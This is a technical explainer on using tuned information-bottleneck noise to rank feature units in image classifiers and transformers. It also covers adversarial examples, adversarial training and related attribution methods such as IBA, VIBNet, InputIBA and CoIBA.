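# Ranking feature units and finding brittle ones with information-bottleneck noise

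## Feature units, injected noise and adversarial examples

To study a trained neural network by noise injection, an experimenter adds random values to the numbers the network computes internally, leaves its learned weights unchanged, and measures how much the output deteriorates. The more noise a component can take without ruining the output, the less the network depends on that component's exact value. Since about 2020, researchers have used an optimiser to set the amount of noise for each component, with an objective from information theory called the information bottleneck. They have used the tuned noise levels to rank components by how much a prediction depends on them, and to separate robust components from brittle ones, through which a small deliberate change to the input can disrupt the prediction.

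### A classifier cut in two

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It can be trained to sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten classes such as dog, cat, airplane and truck. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. We can split the network after its last convolutional layer, as Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) do with their networks in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*. In their notation, f_l is everything before the split and f_l+ is everything after it. The first part turns a photograph x into an internal representation f_l(x), and the second part turns that representation into ten probabilities, one per class.

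A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations, one for every image position. A high activation means that the filter's pattern is strongly present at that position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels. A feature unit, or unit, is a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a layer without channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, including weighted mixtures of neurons.

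Single channels can matter a good deal. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from a VGG-16 that recognises 365 kinds of scene by forcing their output to zero. When they removed the 20 units most important for "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scenes hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

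Removing units this way amounts to multiplying the representation by a mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps some units and switches the others off. Injected noise is a graded version of the same intervention. For unit k, the experimenter replaces the activation with

z_k = f_l(x)_k + σ_k · ε_k,

where ε_k is a fresh random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ_k sets the strength. If the activation is 2 and σ_k is 0.5, the second part of the network receives something between 1 and 3 about 95% of the time. If σ_k is 10, the 2 has practically vanished. Some methods also fade the signal out as the noise comes in, so that at full strength noise stands in its place.

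### Information in bits

How much of the signal gets through? Information theory answers in bits, starting from entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

For ten equally likely classes, the entropy is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Suppose a unit is active for five of the ten classes and silent for the rest. Knowing whether the unit is active leaves five possible classes, or about 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about the class.

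The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z)/q(z)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², it has a closed form:

D_KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²] / (2σ₂²) − ½.

The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. It depends on which distribution is the reference. With equal means, comparing a distribution of variance 1 to a reference of variance 9 gives 0.94 bits, while swapping the two gives 4.19 bits.

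Mutual information is the average KL divergence, over all photographs, between the noisy unit's distribution given one photograph, p(z|x), and its distribution over all photographs, p(z). As a simplified example, if a unit's activation varies across photographs like a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, noise with variance 1 leaves ½ log₂(1 + 4/1) = 1.16 bits of information about the photograph. Noise with variance 16 leaves 0.16 bits.

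### The information bottleneck

Most of the information in a photograph is irrelevant to whether it shows a dog. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this kind of observation into an optimisation problem. One of their examples was speech: a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it keeps the words. They looked for a compressed version Z of a signal X that keeps as much information as possible about a second variable Y, which defines what counts as relevant. In the form that the later noise methods use, the goal is

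max I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The first term rewards information about the label, the second charges for information about the input, and β sets the price. A large β means heavy compression. (Tishby and colleagues themselves put β on the other term and minimised I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so in their paper a large β means little compression.)

Neither term can be computed for a deep network, because each requires sums over every possible image. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both with bounds that can be used to train a network.

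The first term needs the true probability of each label given z. Alemi and colleagues substituted a decoder d(y|z), an ordinary classifier that reads z and outputs class probabilities. Since KL divergence cannot be negative, the substitution can only lower the total:

I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log d(y|z)] + H(Y).

H(Y) depends on the data alone, so raising this lower bound means lowering −log d(y|z), the familiar cross-entropy loss.

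The second term needs p(z), the distribution of the representation over all images. In its place goes a reference distribution q(Z), which Alemi and colleagues write as r(z) and fix as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension:

I(Z;X) ≤ E over x of D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ q(z)].

The right-hand side exceeds the true mutual information by exactly D_KL[p(z) ‖ q(z)], so the bound holds for any reference q(z), but a poor one makes it loose. The unit from before has variance 4 and noise variance 1, so its true distribution over all photographs has variance 5. With that distribution as the reference, the bound equals the true mutual information of 1.16 bits. With a reference of variance 1, the bound rises to 2.89 bits.

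The average divergence is an upper bound on the information a unit transmits only if the reference q(Z) is the same distribution for every input. Suppose q(Z) is instead centred on each photograph's own activation, with variance 1. It then matches p(z|x) every time, so the average divergence is 0 bits, although the unit still transmits 1.16 bits. The KL term in an objective can therefore lose its information-theoretic meaning if the reference depends on the input.

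With both bounds in place, the bottleneck objective is a loss to minimise:

−log d(y|z) + β · D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ q(z)],

averaged over the data and the noise. The first part is the prediction loss and the second the information loss. Writing z as a mean plus σ·ε keeps the randomness in ε, so that ordinary gradient descent can adjust σ. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got 1.13% errors with β = 0.001, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. The error shot up once β passed roughly 0.01. They attribute this to the representation holding less than log₂ 10 bits, too few to tell ten digits apart.

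Alemi and colleagues trained the whole network together with its noise. To study an existing network, one can freeze its weights, use f_l+ as the decoder and tune only the noise. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) did this in *Restricting the Flow* to score image regions in bits.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two panda pictures that look identical to a person, though the network labels only one of them correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that such changes could fool deep networks, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

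The usual rule for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each pixel value in an image by at most 8/255 of its full range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers can't test every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy for one ordinarily trained network.

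*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a whole network in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted range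 after each one.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as training material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over weights θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ to each image, in practice by PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. This method improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists from the RobustBench leaderboard is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images, while the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate on clean images.

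Training with random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, and that training on such examples reduced this to 17.9%. Training on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Methods that rank and sort feature units inject noise into internal units rather than pixels, but the direction of that noise is also random, so a unit's tolerance of it is not by itself evidence that the unit resists attack.

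In experiments by Alemi and colleagues, an attack that cut ordinary MNIST networks to 0% accuracy did much less damage to bottleneck networks. Switching the noise off at test time made no noticeable difference, so the protection did not come from noise blocking the attack as it passed through. Some of the protection also remained as β approached zero, which they attributed to the mathematical form of the classifier.

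### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks succeed because networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but are easy to manipulate. Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from the input to a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

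E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. For example, two features might both have an average correlation of 0.5 with the label, so ordinary training does not favor either one. If an attacker can lower the first feature's correlation by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.3 or above and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower the second's by 0.9, it falls to −0.4 and the feature points to the wrong class.

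To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that a standard network assigned each to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with that class, so the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The team concluded that non-robust features are predictive, though other researchers dispute how real such features are.

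In these definitions, features are functions of the input, measured by averages over a whole dataset. A neuron's activation is one such function, and so is a channel's once its grid is reduced to a single number. But the definitions do not guarantee that robust and non-robust features fall into separate units, so one unit could respond to both. They also do not determine which features matter for a single image, since a feature can be useful on average and contribute nothing to that image.

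For the dog photograph and the cut network, the two practical questions are which of the 512 units the prediction "dog" depends on, and which units an attacker would exploit to change it to "cat". Bau and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as attacks on the units that are important for a class. If that is right, the two sets of units would overlap heavily.

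## Ranking units by the information they pass on

To find out which of the 512 units the prediction "dog" depends on, we can block as much of their signal as possible and see which signals have to stay if the network is to go on predicting "dog". Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), the method of Schulz and colleagues, does this for one photograph and one chosen label at a time:

1. Pick a layer and freeze the network's weights.
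2. Run several thousand ordinary images through the network, and record the mean and variance of every activation in that layer.
3. Feed in the photograph of interest, and replace part of each activation with noise of the same mean and variance.
4. Tune the share of noise, activation by activation, so that the network still predicts the label while the layer transmits as little information as possible.
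5. Compute how many bits each activation still transmits.

IBA tunes the share of noise separately for each position in a channel's grid. An entry here means one position in one channel. In VGG-16, four rounds of pooling shrink a 32 × 32 photograph to a 2 × 2 grid by the last convolutional layer, so each of that layer's 512 units has four entries, for a total of 2,048. A single neuron has one entry.

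### Replacing signal with noise

The noise rule is

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

R is the entry's activation for this photograph, and ε is drawn from a Gaussian with the entry's usual mean μ_R and variance σ_R². The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the rest of the network receives only noise.

Suppose an entry has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 over ordinary images, and the dog photograph gives it an activation of 2. At λ = 0.9, the next layer receives a value with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 0.05. At λ = 0.5, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. At λ = 0, the value does not depend on the photograph.

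IBA fades the signal out as it adds noise because the later layers were trained on activations with a certain spread. Adding enough noise to hide the signal without fading it would widen that spread many times over. The prediction might then fail because the values are unusual, whether or not the lost signal mattered. Under IBA's rule, a fully suppressed entry still produces values of an ordinary size. When an entry is partly suppressed, the spread matches the original only approximately. With λ fixed at 0.5, for example, the variance of Z over all photographs is (0.25 + 0.25)σ_R², half the original.

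The means and variances come from the data. According to the documentation for IBA, the software library Schulz and colleagues released, 10,000 images usually give decent estimates. Its example code uses 5,000. The library also sets a minimum of 0.01 for each standard deviation. Without this minimum, an entry that rarely varies could get a very large score for a tiny deviation, because the score depends on how many standard deviations the activation lies from its mean.

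### The score of one entry

For a given photograph, Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ_R and variance (1 − λ)²σ_R². IBA compares it to a reference distribution Q(Z) with mean μ_R and variance σ_R², which is the same for every photograph. Both are Gaussian, so the closed form for their KL divergence applies. The ratio of the standard deviations is 1/(1 − λ), and the means differ by λ(R − μ_R). If r = (R − μ_R)/σ_R is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the score is

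D_KL = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r²]/2 − ½ nats.

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) derive a more general formula with a second mask. Setting that mask to zero gives the same result.

At λ = 0.5 and r = 2, the terms are 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. Other values:

| λ | Score at r = 0 | Score at r = 2 |
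|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |
| 0.993 | 6.50 bits | 9.35 bits |

The activation enters the formula only through λ²r²/2. The rest depends on λ alone, so an entry exactly at its own mean still scores bits. This makes sense because a value close to the mean rules out the unusually high and low activations that other photographs produce. For example, the prediction "dog" might well depend on a unit for airplane wings staying at its normal level.

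So this ranking differs from a ranking by activation strength. An entry at its mean with λ = 0.9 scores 2.61 bits, more than twice the score of an entry two standard deviations above its mean with λ = 0.5.

The bits also measure information about the activation, not about the label, so a single entry can score 4.94 bits even though naming one of ten equally likely classes takes only 3.32. The label affects the score only through the tuning of λ, and the score is then computed from the tuned λ. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticise this indirectness in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*.

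### Tuning the noise

In IBA's bottleneck objective, the information loss is the sum of the scores of all entries. Raising λ makes the prediction easier but costs information. For one entry, the cost of a small increase in λ is β times

1/(1 − λ) − (1 − λ) + λr².

With r = 0 this factor is 0 at λ = 0, 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and 9.9 at λ = 0.9. The penalty is tiny for a little signal and large for a nearly clean one, so an entry ends up with a high λ only if the prediction would be much worse without it. An entry that helps slightly tends to settle at a small λ above zero.

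Schulz and colleagues write λ as a sigmoid, λ = 1/(1 + e^−α), and adjust α instead of λ. α can take any value, while λ stays between 0 and 1 without clipping and never reaches exactly 1, where the score would be infinite. Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993, so the network begins with nearly all its information and its normal prediction. Tuning then removes information that the prediction doesn't need.

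The tuning takes ten steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1. That would be far too high for training a network. But when the gradients keep pointing the same way, Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so ten steps are about enough to take α from 5 to −5, and λ from 0.993 to 0.007. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps would only lower λ to about 0.98.

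Each step uses ten copies of the photograph with different random noise. A single draw of noise might happen to help or hurt the prediction, so averaging over ten steadies the gradient. One explanation therefore takes 100 noisy runs of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists as IBA's main drawback that it needs a fresh optimisation for each explanation.

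The weight β must account for the size of the layer. In the VGG-16 layer that Schulz and colleagues used for larger photographs, the feature map has 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions, or 401,408 entries. At the start, each entry transmits about 5 nats on average, or about 2 million nats in total. With β = 1, this information loss would be far larger than the prediction loss, which is 0.69 when the network gives the label a probability of one half.

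Schulz and colleagues therefore set β = 10/k, where k is the number of entries, which makes the penalty 10 times the mean score per entry. The penalty then starts at about 50, still large enough to remove most of the information. In their table for ResNet-50, another image classifier, the mean information loss falls from 2.500 before tuning to 0.098 after it. The formula gives 5.0 before tuning, twice their figure, so the table is safer for comparing settings than for absolute amounts. The scores change with β, and a β 100 times larger removes all the information, so the prediction is lost too.

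The last setting is smoothing. Pooling layers, and convolutions that move more than one position at a time, skip parts of their input, and the tuned λ values can overfit to the resulting grid pattern. To prevent this, Schulz and colleagues blur the λ values across neighbouring positions at every step of the tuning. This averages the gradients that create the pattern, whereas blurring the finished map would only hide it. A layer of single neurons has no neighbouring positions, so smoothing does not apply.

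Schulz and colleagues chose these values by grid search, keeping the settings whose heatmaps did best in a test that blanked out image tiles in order of score. This optimised the settings for finding regions of a picture, so anyone using them to rank channels should probably recheck at least β.

### From entries to heatmaps and rankings

After tuning, every entry has its own score. We can add these scores across positions to get a total for each unit, or across units to get a total for each position. For example, with two units and four positions, unit A might score 4.94, 2.61, 0 and 0 bits, while unit B scores 1.18 bits at every position.

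Adding over the channels gives one number per position: 6.12, 3.79, 1.18 and 1.18 bits. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, these numbers form a heatmap of where the information comes from. Schulz and colleagues present and test this heatmap. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adds over features in the same way to score each token in a text. Adding over the positions instead gives each unit an importance score, 7.55 bits for A and 4.72 for B, and sorting by this score ranks the units.

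The IBA library makes both possible. Its default output is a heatmap in bits, but its *capacity* function returns the scores in nats, with separate dimensions for channel, height and width.

Summing over positions favours units that pass on information at many positions. If unit B had scored 2 bits at each position, it would have ranked above A, though A would still have the highest single entry. Ranking units by their maximum would give a different order, and the objective doesn't determine which ranking is right. For this reason alone, I would not read much into small gaps between units.

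The choice of layer also depends on the purpose. Schulz and colleagues prefer a middle layer for heatmaps, because a late layer's coarse grid blurs the image. Blur does not matter when ranking units, and a late layer has the advantage that the Gaussian reference fits better there.

### Why the bits are too high on average

The reference Q(Z) treats all entries as independent. They aren't: neighbouring positions overlap in what they see, and several channels may respond to the same ear. To see what this does to the bits, we can split the average information loss over all photographs into three parts, as *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) does for a related objective:

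E[D_KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))] = I(X;Z) + D_KL[p(z) ‖ ∏ p(z_i)] + Σ D_KL[p(z_i) ‖ q(z_i)].

I(X;Z) is the true mutual information. The KL divergence after it is the total correlation, which measures how far the entries are from being independent. The final sum measures how badly each entry's own distribution fits its Gaussian reference. Because the total correlation is never negative, ignoring the dependence between entries can only add bits to the average. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (2021) uses the same split.

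In an extreme case, two entries with Gaussian activations are exact copies of each other, and both have λ = 0.5. Averaged over photographs, IBA's formula gives 0.64 bits for each, or 1.28 bits together. But after noise is added, the two entries still carry overlapping information, and together they pass on only 0.79 bits. Of the excess, 0.21 bits come from the total correlation and 0.28 from the reference distribution, which has twice the variance of Z at λ = 0.5.

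The inequality can fail for a single photograph. If we compare the noisy value of one of these entries with the true distribution of Z instead of the reference, the entry transmits 0.14 bits at r = 0, so IBA's score of 0.46 is too high. At r = 2 it transmits 1.58 bits, so the score of 1.18 is too low. IBA is normally used on one photograph at a time, but its scores are an upper bound only when averaged over many photographs.

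The overestimate also affects the tuning. Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to successively earlier layers of a VGG-16, using a photograph of a broom. The overestimate was larger in layers closer to the input, so the objective penalised information too heavily and the optimiser added too much noise. At the first layer, the broom had almost disappeared from the heatmap.

### One photograph or a trained readout

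The method described so far fits λ to one photograph at a time. Schulz and colleagues also built the Readout Bottleneck, which trains a second, small network to predict λ. The image first passes through the classifier without noise, while the readout network collects feature maps from several depths. It uses these to predict a λ for every entry, and the image then passes through the classifier again with the corresponding noise. The readout network learns from the whole training set, with the same objective. Once trained, it can score a new photograph without further optimisation.

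Schulz and colleagues generally advise fitting each photograph separately, which gave them better results and needs no training beyond estimating the means and variances. Oddly, adding noise this way also raises the network's accuracy. Their ResNet-50 puts the correct class first for 76.0% of images without noise and for 98.4% with λ tuned per photograph at β = 10/k. With the readout network, accuracy drops to 66.0%.

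Noise can make a classifier more accurate because the optimiser is given the correct label and can mask evidence against it. For at least 22% of the images, this turned a wrong prediction into a correct one. The scores for those images therefore explain a prediction that the network does not make without the noise. Using the network's own prediction as the label avoids this mismatch, but the optimiser still fits the noise to a label given in advance.

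In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) call the resulting error hindsight bias. The optimiser finds a small set of parts that would have been enough for the answer, but these may not be the parts the network used. To avoid this, they learn one masking rule from many examples and give it only what the network has computed up to the point where the mask is applied. The Readout Bottleneck also learns from many examples, but its inputs include layers after the noise, including the final one.

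Training a readout does not guarantee good scores either. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted IBA's trained readout to a network that compares how many connections of two colours a small graph contains, and removed the readout's access to later layers. The adapted IBA found 51.5% of the connections the network was known to need to count, and 55.3% of its selections were correct. Their own method found all of them, and 98.8% of its selections were correct. The comparison is a little unfair to IBA, which was designed for images and does not make yes-or-no selections.

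### What a score near zero guarantees

A score of exactly zero requires λ = 0, so the network receives only noise from that entry. If the network still predicts "dog", the entry's information is not necessary for that prediction. The same holds for all zero-scoring entries together, since the tuning replaces them at the same time. Few attribution methods offer a guarantee this definite, and Schulz and colleagues rightly present it as an advantage of their method.

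The guarantee holds only if the network still makes the same prediction with the noise added. If β is too high, the noise removes all the information, so every score is near zero and the scores can't be used to tell which units the network needs. The guarantee also applies only to replacing units with this particular noise. Setting a unit to zero could still disrupt the later layers if the unit's usual value is far from zero.

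Units with scores near zero can still pass on some signal. An entry at its mean with a score of 0.01 bits has a λ of about 0.08, so 8% of its signal still gets through. Across 401,408 entries, scores of 0.01 bits add up to about 4,000 bits. The way to confirm that a group of low-scoring units is dispensable is to set λ to 0 for all of them and run the network again.

A unit can also score low even though it affects the prediction. A unit that supports "cat" makes "dog" harder to predict, so the optimiser may replace it with noise when the target is "dog", and it can then score as low as a unit with no effect. Zhu and colleagues object that a KL divergence is never negative and therefore cannot mark such opposing evidence.

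Most importantly, the undisturbed network may use a unit that it does not need, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both digits. But a single 8 is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", so an exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps one 8 and discards the rest. IBA did somewhat better, but it also gave low scores to some digits that the network had to count.

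The gap can be large in networks trained for real tasks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted masks to individual examples in a question-answering network with three graph layers, using their own masking method without the shared rule. Only 0.4% of the connections they kept were in the bottom layer. When they removed that layer's connections, accuracy fell by 26%, more than when they removed any other layer's.

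## Other ways to rank units with noise

IBA ranks units for one photograph and one label. Deleting units permanently requires a ranking that holds for the whole dataset, and comparing two networks requires scores on a common scale. Other methods tune noise for these purposes. They differ in where they add the noise and what they hold fixed, so a high noise level can mean different things in different methods.

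### Deleting units from a network

Two years before IBA, Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, used tuned noise to shrink networks. Their method, VIBNet, multiplies each unit's activation by a random number with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

h = (μ + σ·ε) · f(h_prev).

Here f(h_prev) is the ordinary activation, computed from the previous layer, and ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. With μ = 1 and σ = 0, the unit behaves normally. Each unit has one μ and one σ for all inputs, and VIBNet learns both along with the network's weights.

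The reference distribution for each unit is a Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance that the method also fits. With the best variance filled in, the average KL divergence is ½ ln(1 + μ²/σ²) plus a remainder that does not contain the unit's μ or σ. Dai and colleagues drop the remainder, absorb the ½ into the weight γ, and minimise

L · (prediction loss) + Σ over layers of γ · Σ over units of ln(1 + μ²/σ²),

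where L is the number of layers and γ does the work of β. Without the remainder, which can be very large for a unit that is often close to zero, the penalty is no longer an upper bound on information. Dai and colleagues concede this. They treat the bottleneck as "loose inspiration" and defend the objective by its tendency to switch units off.

That tendency comes from the logarithm in the penalty. Two units that each have a signal-to-noise ratio μ²/σ² of 10 add a total penalty of 2 ln 11 = 4.80, while one unit at 20 and one at 0 add only ln 21 = 3.04. The penalty is therefore lower when the signal is concentrated in a few units. After training, VIBNet deletes every unit whose ratio is close to zero and runs the rest without noise. The exact threshold made little difference because the ratios of useful and useless units were clearly separated.

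On MNIST, Dai and colleagues started with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. VIBNet kept 97 pixels and reduced the hidden layers to 71 and 33 neurons. The resulting network had 3.59% of the original weights and an error rate of 1.6%. The smallest network from the six competing methods kept 10.01% of the weights and had an error rate of 1.8%. In a slightly modified VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, VIBNet kept 5.45% of the weights, with an error rate of 6.5%.

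These were strong compression results for 2018, but they don't show which units the original network relied on, because the weights change during training and can make up for lost units. If two units carry the same signal, the penalty favours keeping only one, and the other can end up with a ratio of zero even though the original network used both.

### Measuring what a layer ignores

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, and it sometimes ends up more accurate than the same network trained from scratch. To find out why, Cheng, Chen and colleagues measured how much of a photograph each network ignores (*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, 2020).

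Their method holds the weights fixed and adds noise to the input. It looks for the largest noise on each pixel that leaves an internal feature almost unchanged. No label is involved. The journal version, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), gives the loss as

(1/δ²) · E‖f(x + σ·ε) − f(x)‖² − w · Σ H_i, with H_i = ln σ_i + ½ ln(2πe).

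f(x) is the internal feature, δ² measures how strongly that feature reacts to a small standard dose of noise, and w sets the balance between the two terms. H_i is the entropy of the noise on pixel i, and its constant part is about 1.42 nats. A high H_i means that the layer discards most of the information in that pixel.

In a two-pixel photograph with a feature f = 4x₁ + x₂, independent noise causes a mean squared change of 16σ₁² + σ₂² in the feature. If we allow a change of 0.32, the total entropy is largest when each pixel contributes half, so 16σ₁² = 0.16 and σ₂² = 0.16. Then σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.4, and the pixels' entropy scores are −0.88 and 0.50 nats. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only the difference between the scores matters. The first pixel's score is lower by ln 4 nats, or exactly 2 bits, because the feature depends more on that pixel.

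This calculation does not use the pixel values, so for a linear feature the score measures only sensitivity. An IBA score also depends on how unusual the activation is. Because the noise is drawn separately for each pixel, the method misses combined changes that leave the feature the same, such as x₁ rising by 1 while x₂ falls by 4.

The method has the advantage of putting scores on a common scale. Multiplying the feature by 10 makes both the squared change and δ² 100 times larger, so the scores stay the same. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues multiplied the weights of one VGG-16 layer by 4 and divided those of the next by 4, which left the network's output unchanged. This changed the size of the gradient-based scores they compared, but not of the entropy scores.

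The method divides each photograph into a 16 × 16 grid and gives each cell one noise level. A cell counts as a "knowledge point" if its entropy is well below the background average. In bird photographs, a VGG-11 trained from scratch averaged 25.5 knowledge points on the bird and 11.5 in the background, while one distilled from a larger VGG-19 averaged 41.4 and 8.7.

The published scores rank regions of a photograph, but the same objective could rank feature units. We would add the noise to the 512 channels and hold the output of a later layer nearly constant. A high noise level would mean that the later layer's output hardly depends on the unit. The noise level would not show whether the prediction "dog" depends on that unit, because the later layer also computes things unrelated to dogs.

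### Scoring pixels with a bottleneck

IBA's heatmaps are coarse, and its overestimate of information grows towards the input. To score single pixels despite this, Zhang, Li and colleagues developed InputIBA, which works in three stages:

1. Run IBA at a deep layer.
2. Find noise for the pixels that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. A generator network learns this noise by competing with a second network that tries to tell the two distributions apart.
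3. Build a new reference distribution from the resulting pixel mask, λ_G, and tune a second mask, Λ, with the usual bottleneck objective. The tuned values of Λ are the pixel scores.

Because the new reference depends on the photograph, the information loss no longer has its usual meaning. For example, a pixel two standard deviations from its mean with Λ = 0.5 adds 1.18 bits to the loss if λ_G is 0, but only 0.04 bits if λ_G is 0.9. Keeping a pixel in the third stage adds almost nothing to the loss if the second stage kept it, so the final ranking depends heavily on the earlier stages.

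InputIBA produces sharper maps than IBA. Zhang, Li and colleagues used hand-drawn boxes on 1,000 photographs to measure how well each map concentrated on the labelled object. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA scored 0.356, partly because IBA's maps are coarser. InputIBA took 24 seconds to produce one explanation. It ranks pixels, so a reader interested in internal units needs only its first stage, which is ordinary IBA.

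### Bottlenecks in transformers

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, such as words or image patches, with one vector per token. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* applies IBA to BERT, a 12-layer language model. It adds noise to every dimension of every token's vector after one chosen layer, while keeping the weights and the target label fixed. It ranks tokens by adding up each token's scores over the dimensions. To rank the dimensions, which are the feature units here, one would add up each dimension's scores over the tokens instead.

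The paper tests only the token ranking. In film reviews, removing the 11% of tokens that IBA ranked highest lowered the probability of the target class by 0.229. The drop was 0.090 with integrated gradients, a common gradient-based ranking, and 0.011 with a random ranking. On news articles, IBA did slightly worse than integrated gradients (0.029 against 0.036). Bottlenecks after layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best rankings on film reviews. With β at or below one millionth, the results resembled those from ranking tokens by their activations.

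Later work keeps the same basic noise mask. *TIB* (2026) places one bottleneck in each half of an image–text model, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes the mask as a way to stop a search model from using some of its internal dimensions.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem in vision transformers. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran IBA at different layers and got different maps for the same prediction. In one photograph, the map from one layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlighted parts of the wheels. The further apart the layers were, the more the maps differed, and no single layer gave the best map for most images.

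Their method, CoIBA, therefore adds noise at several layers at once. Each patch has one λ, shared across these layers and all dimensions of the patch's vector. According to the supplementary material, the smaller models have bottlenecks at layers 4 to 12. CoIBA averages the information loss over the layers. A patch with λ = 0 gets pure noise at every bottleneck, so if the prediction doesn't change, it doesn't depend on that patch's own signal at any of those layers.

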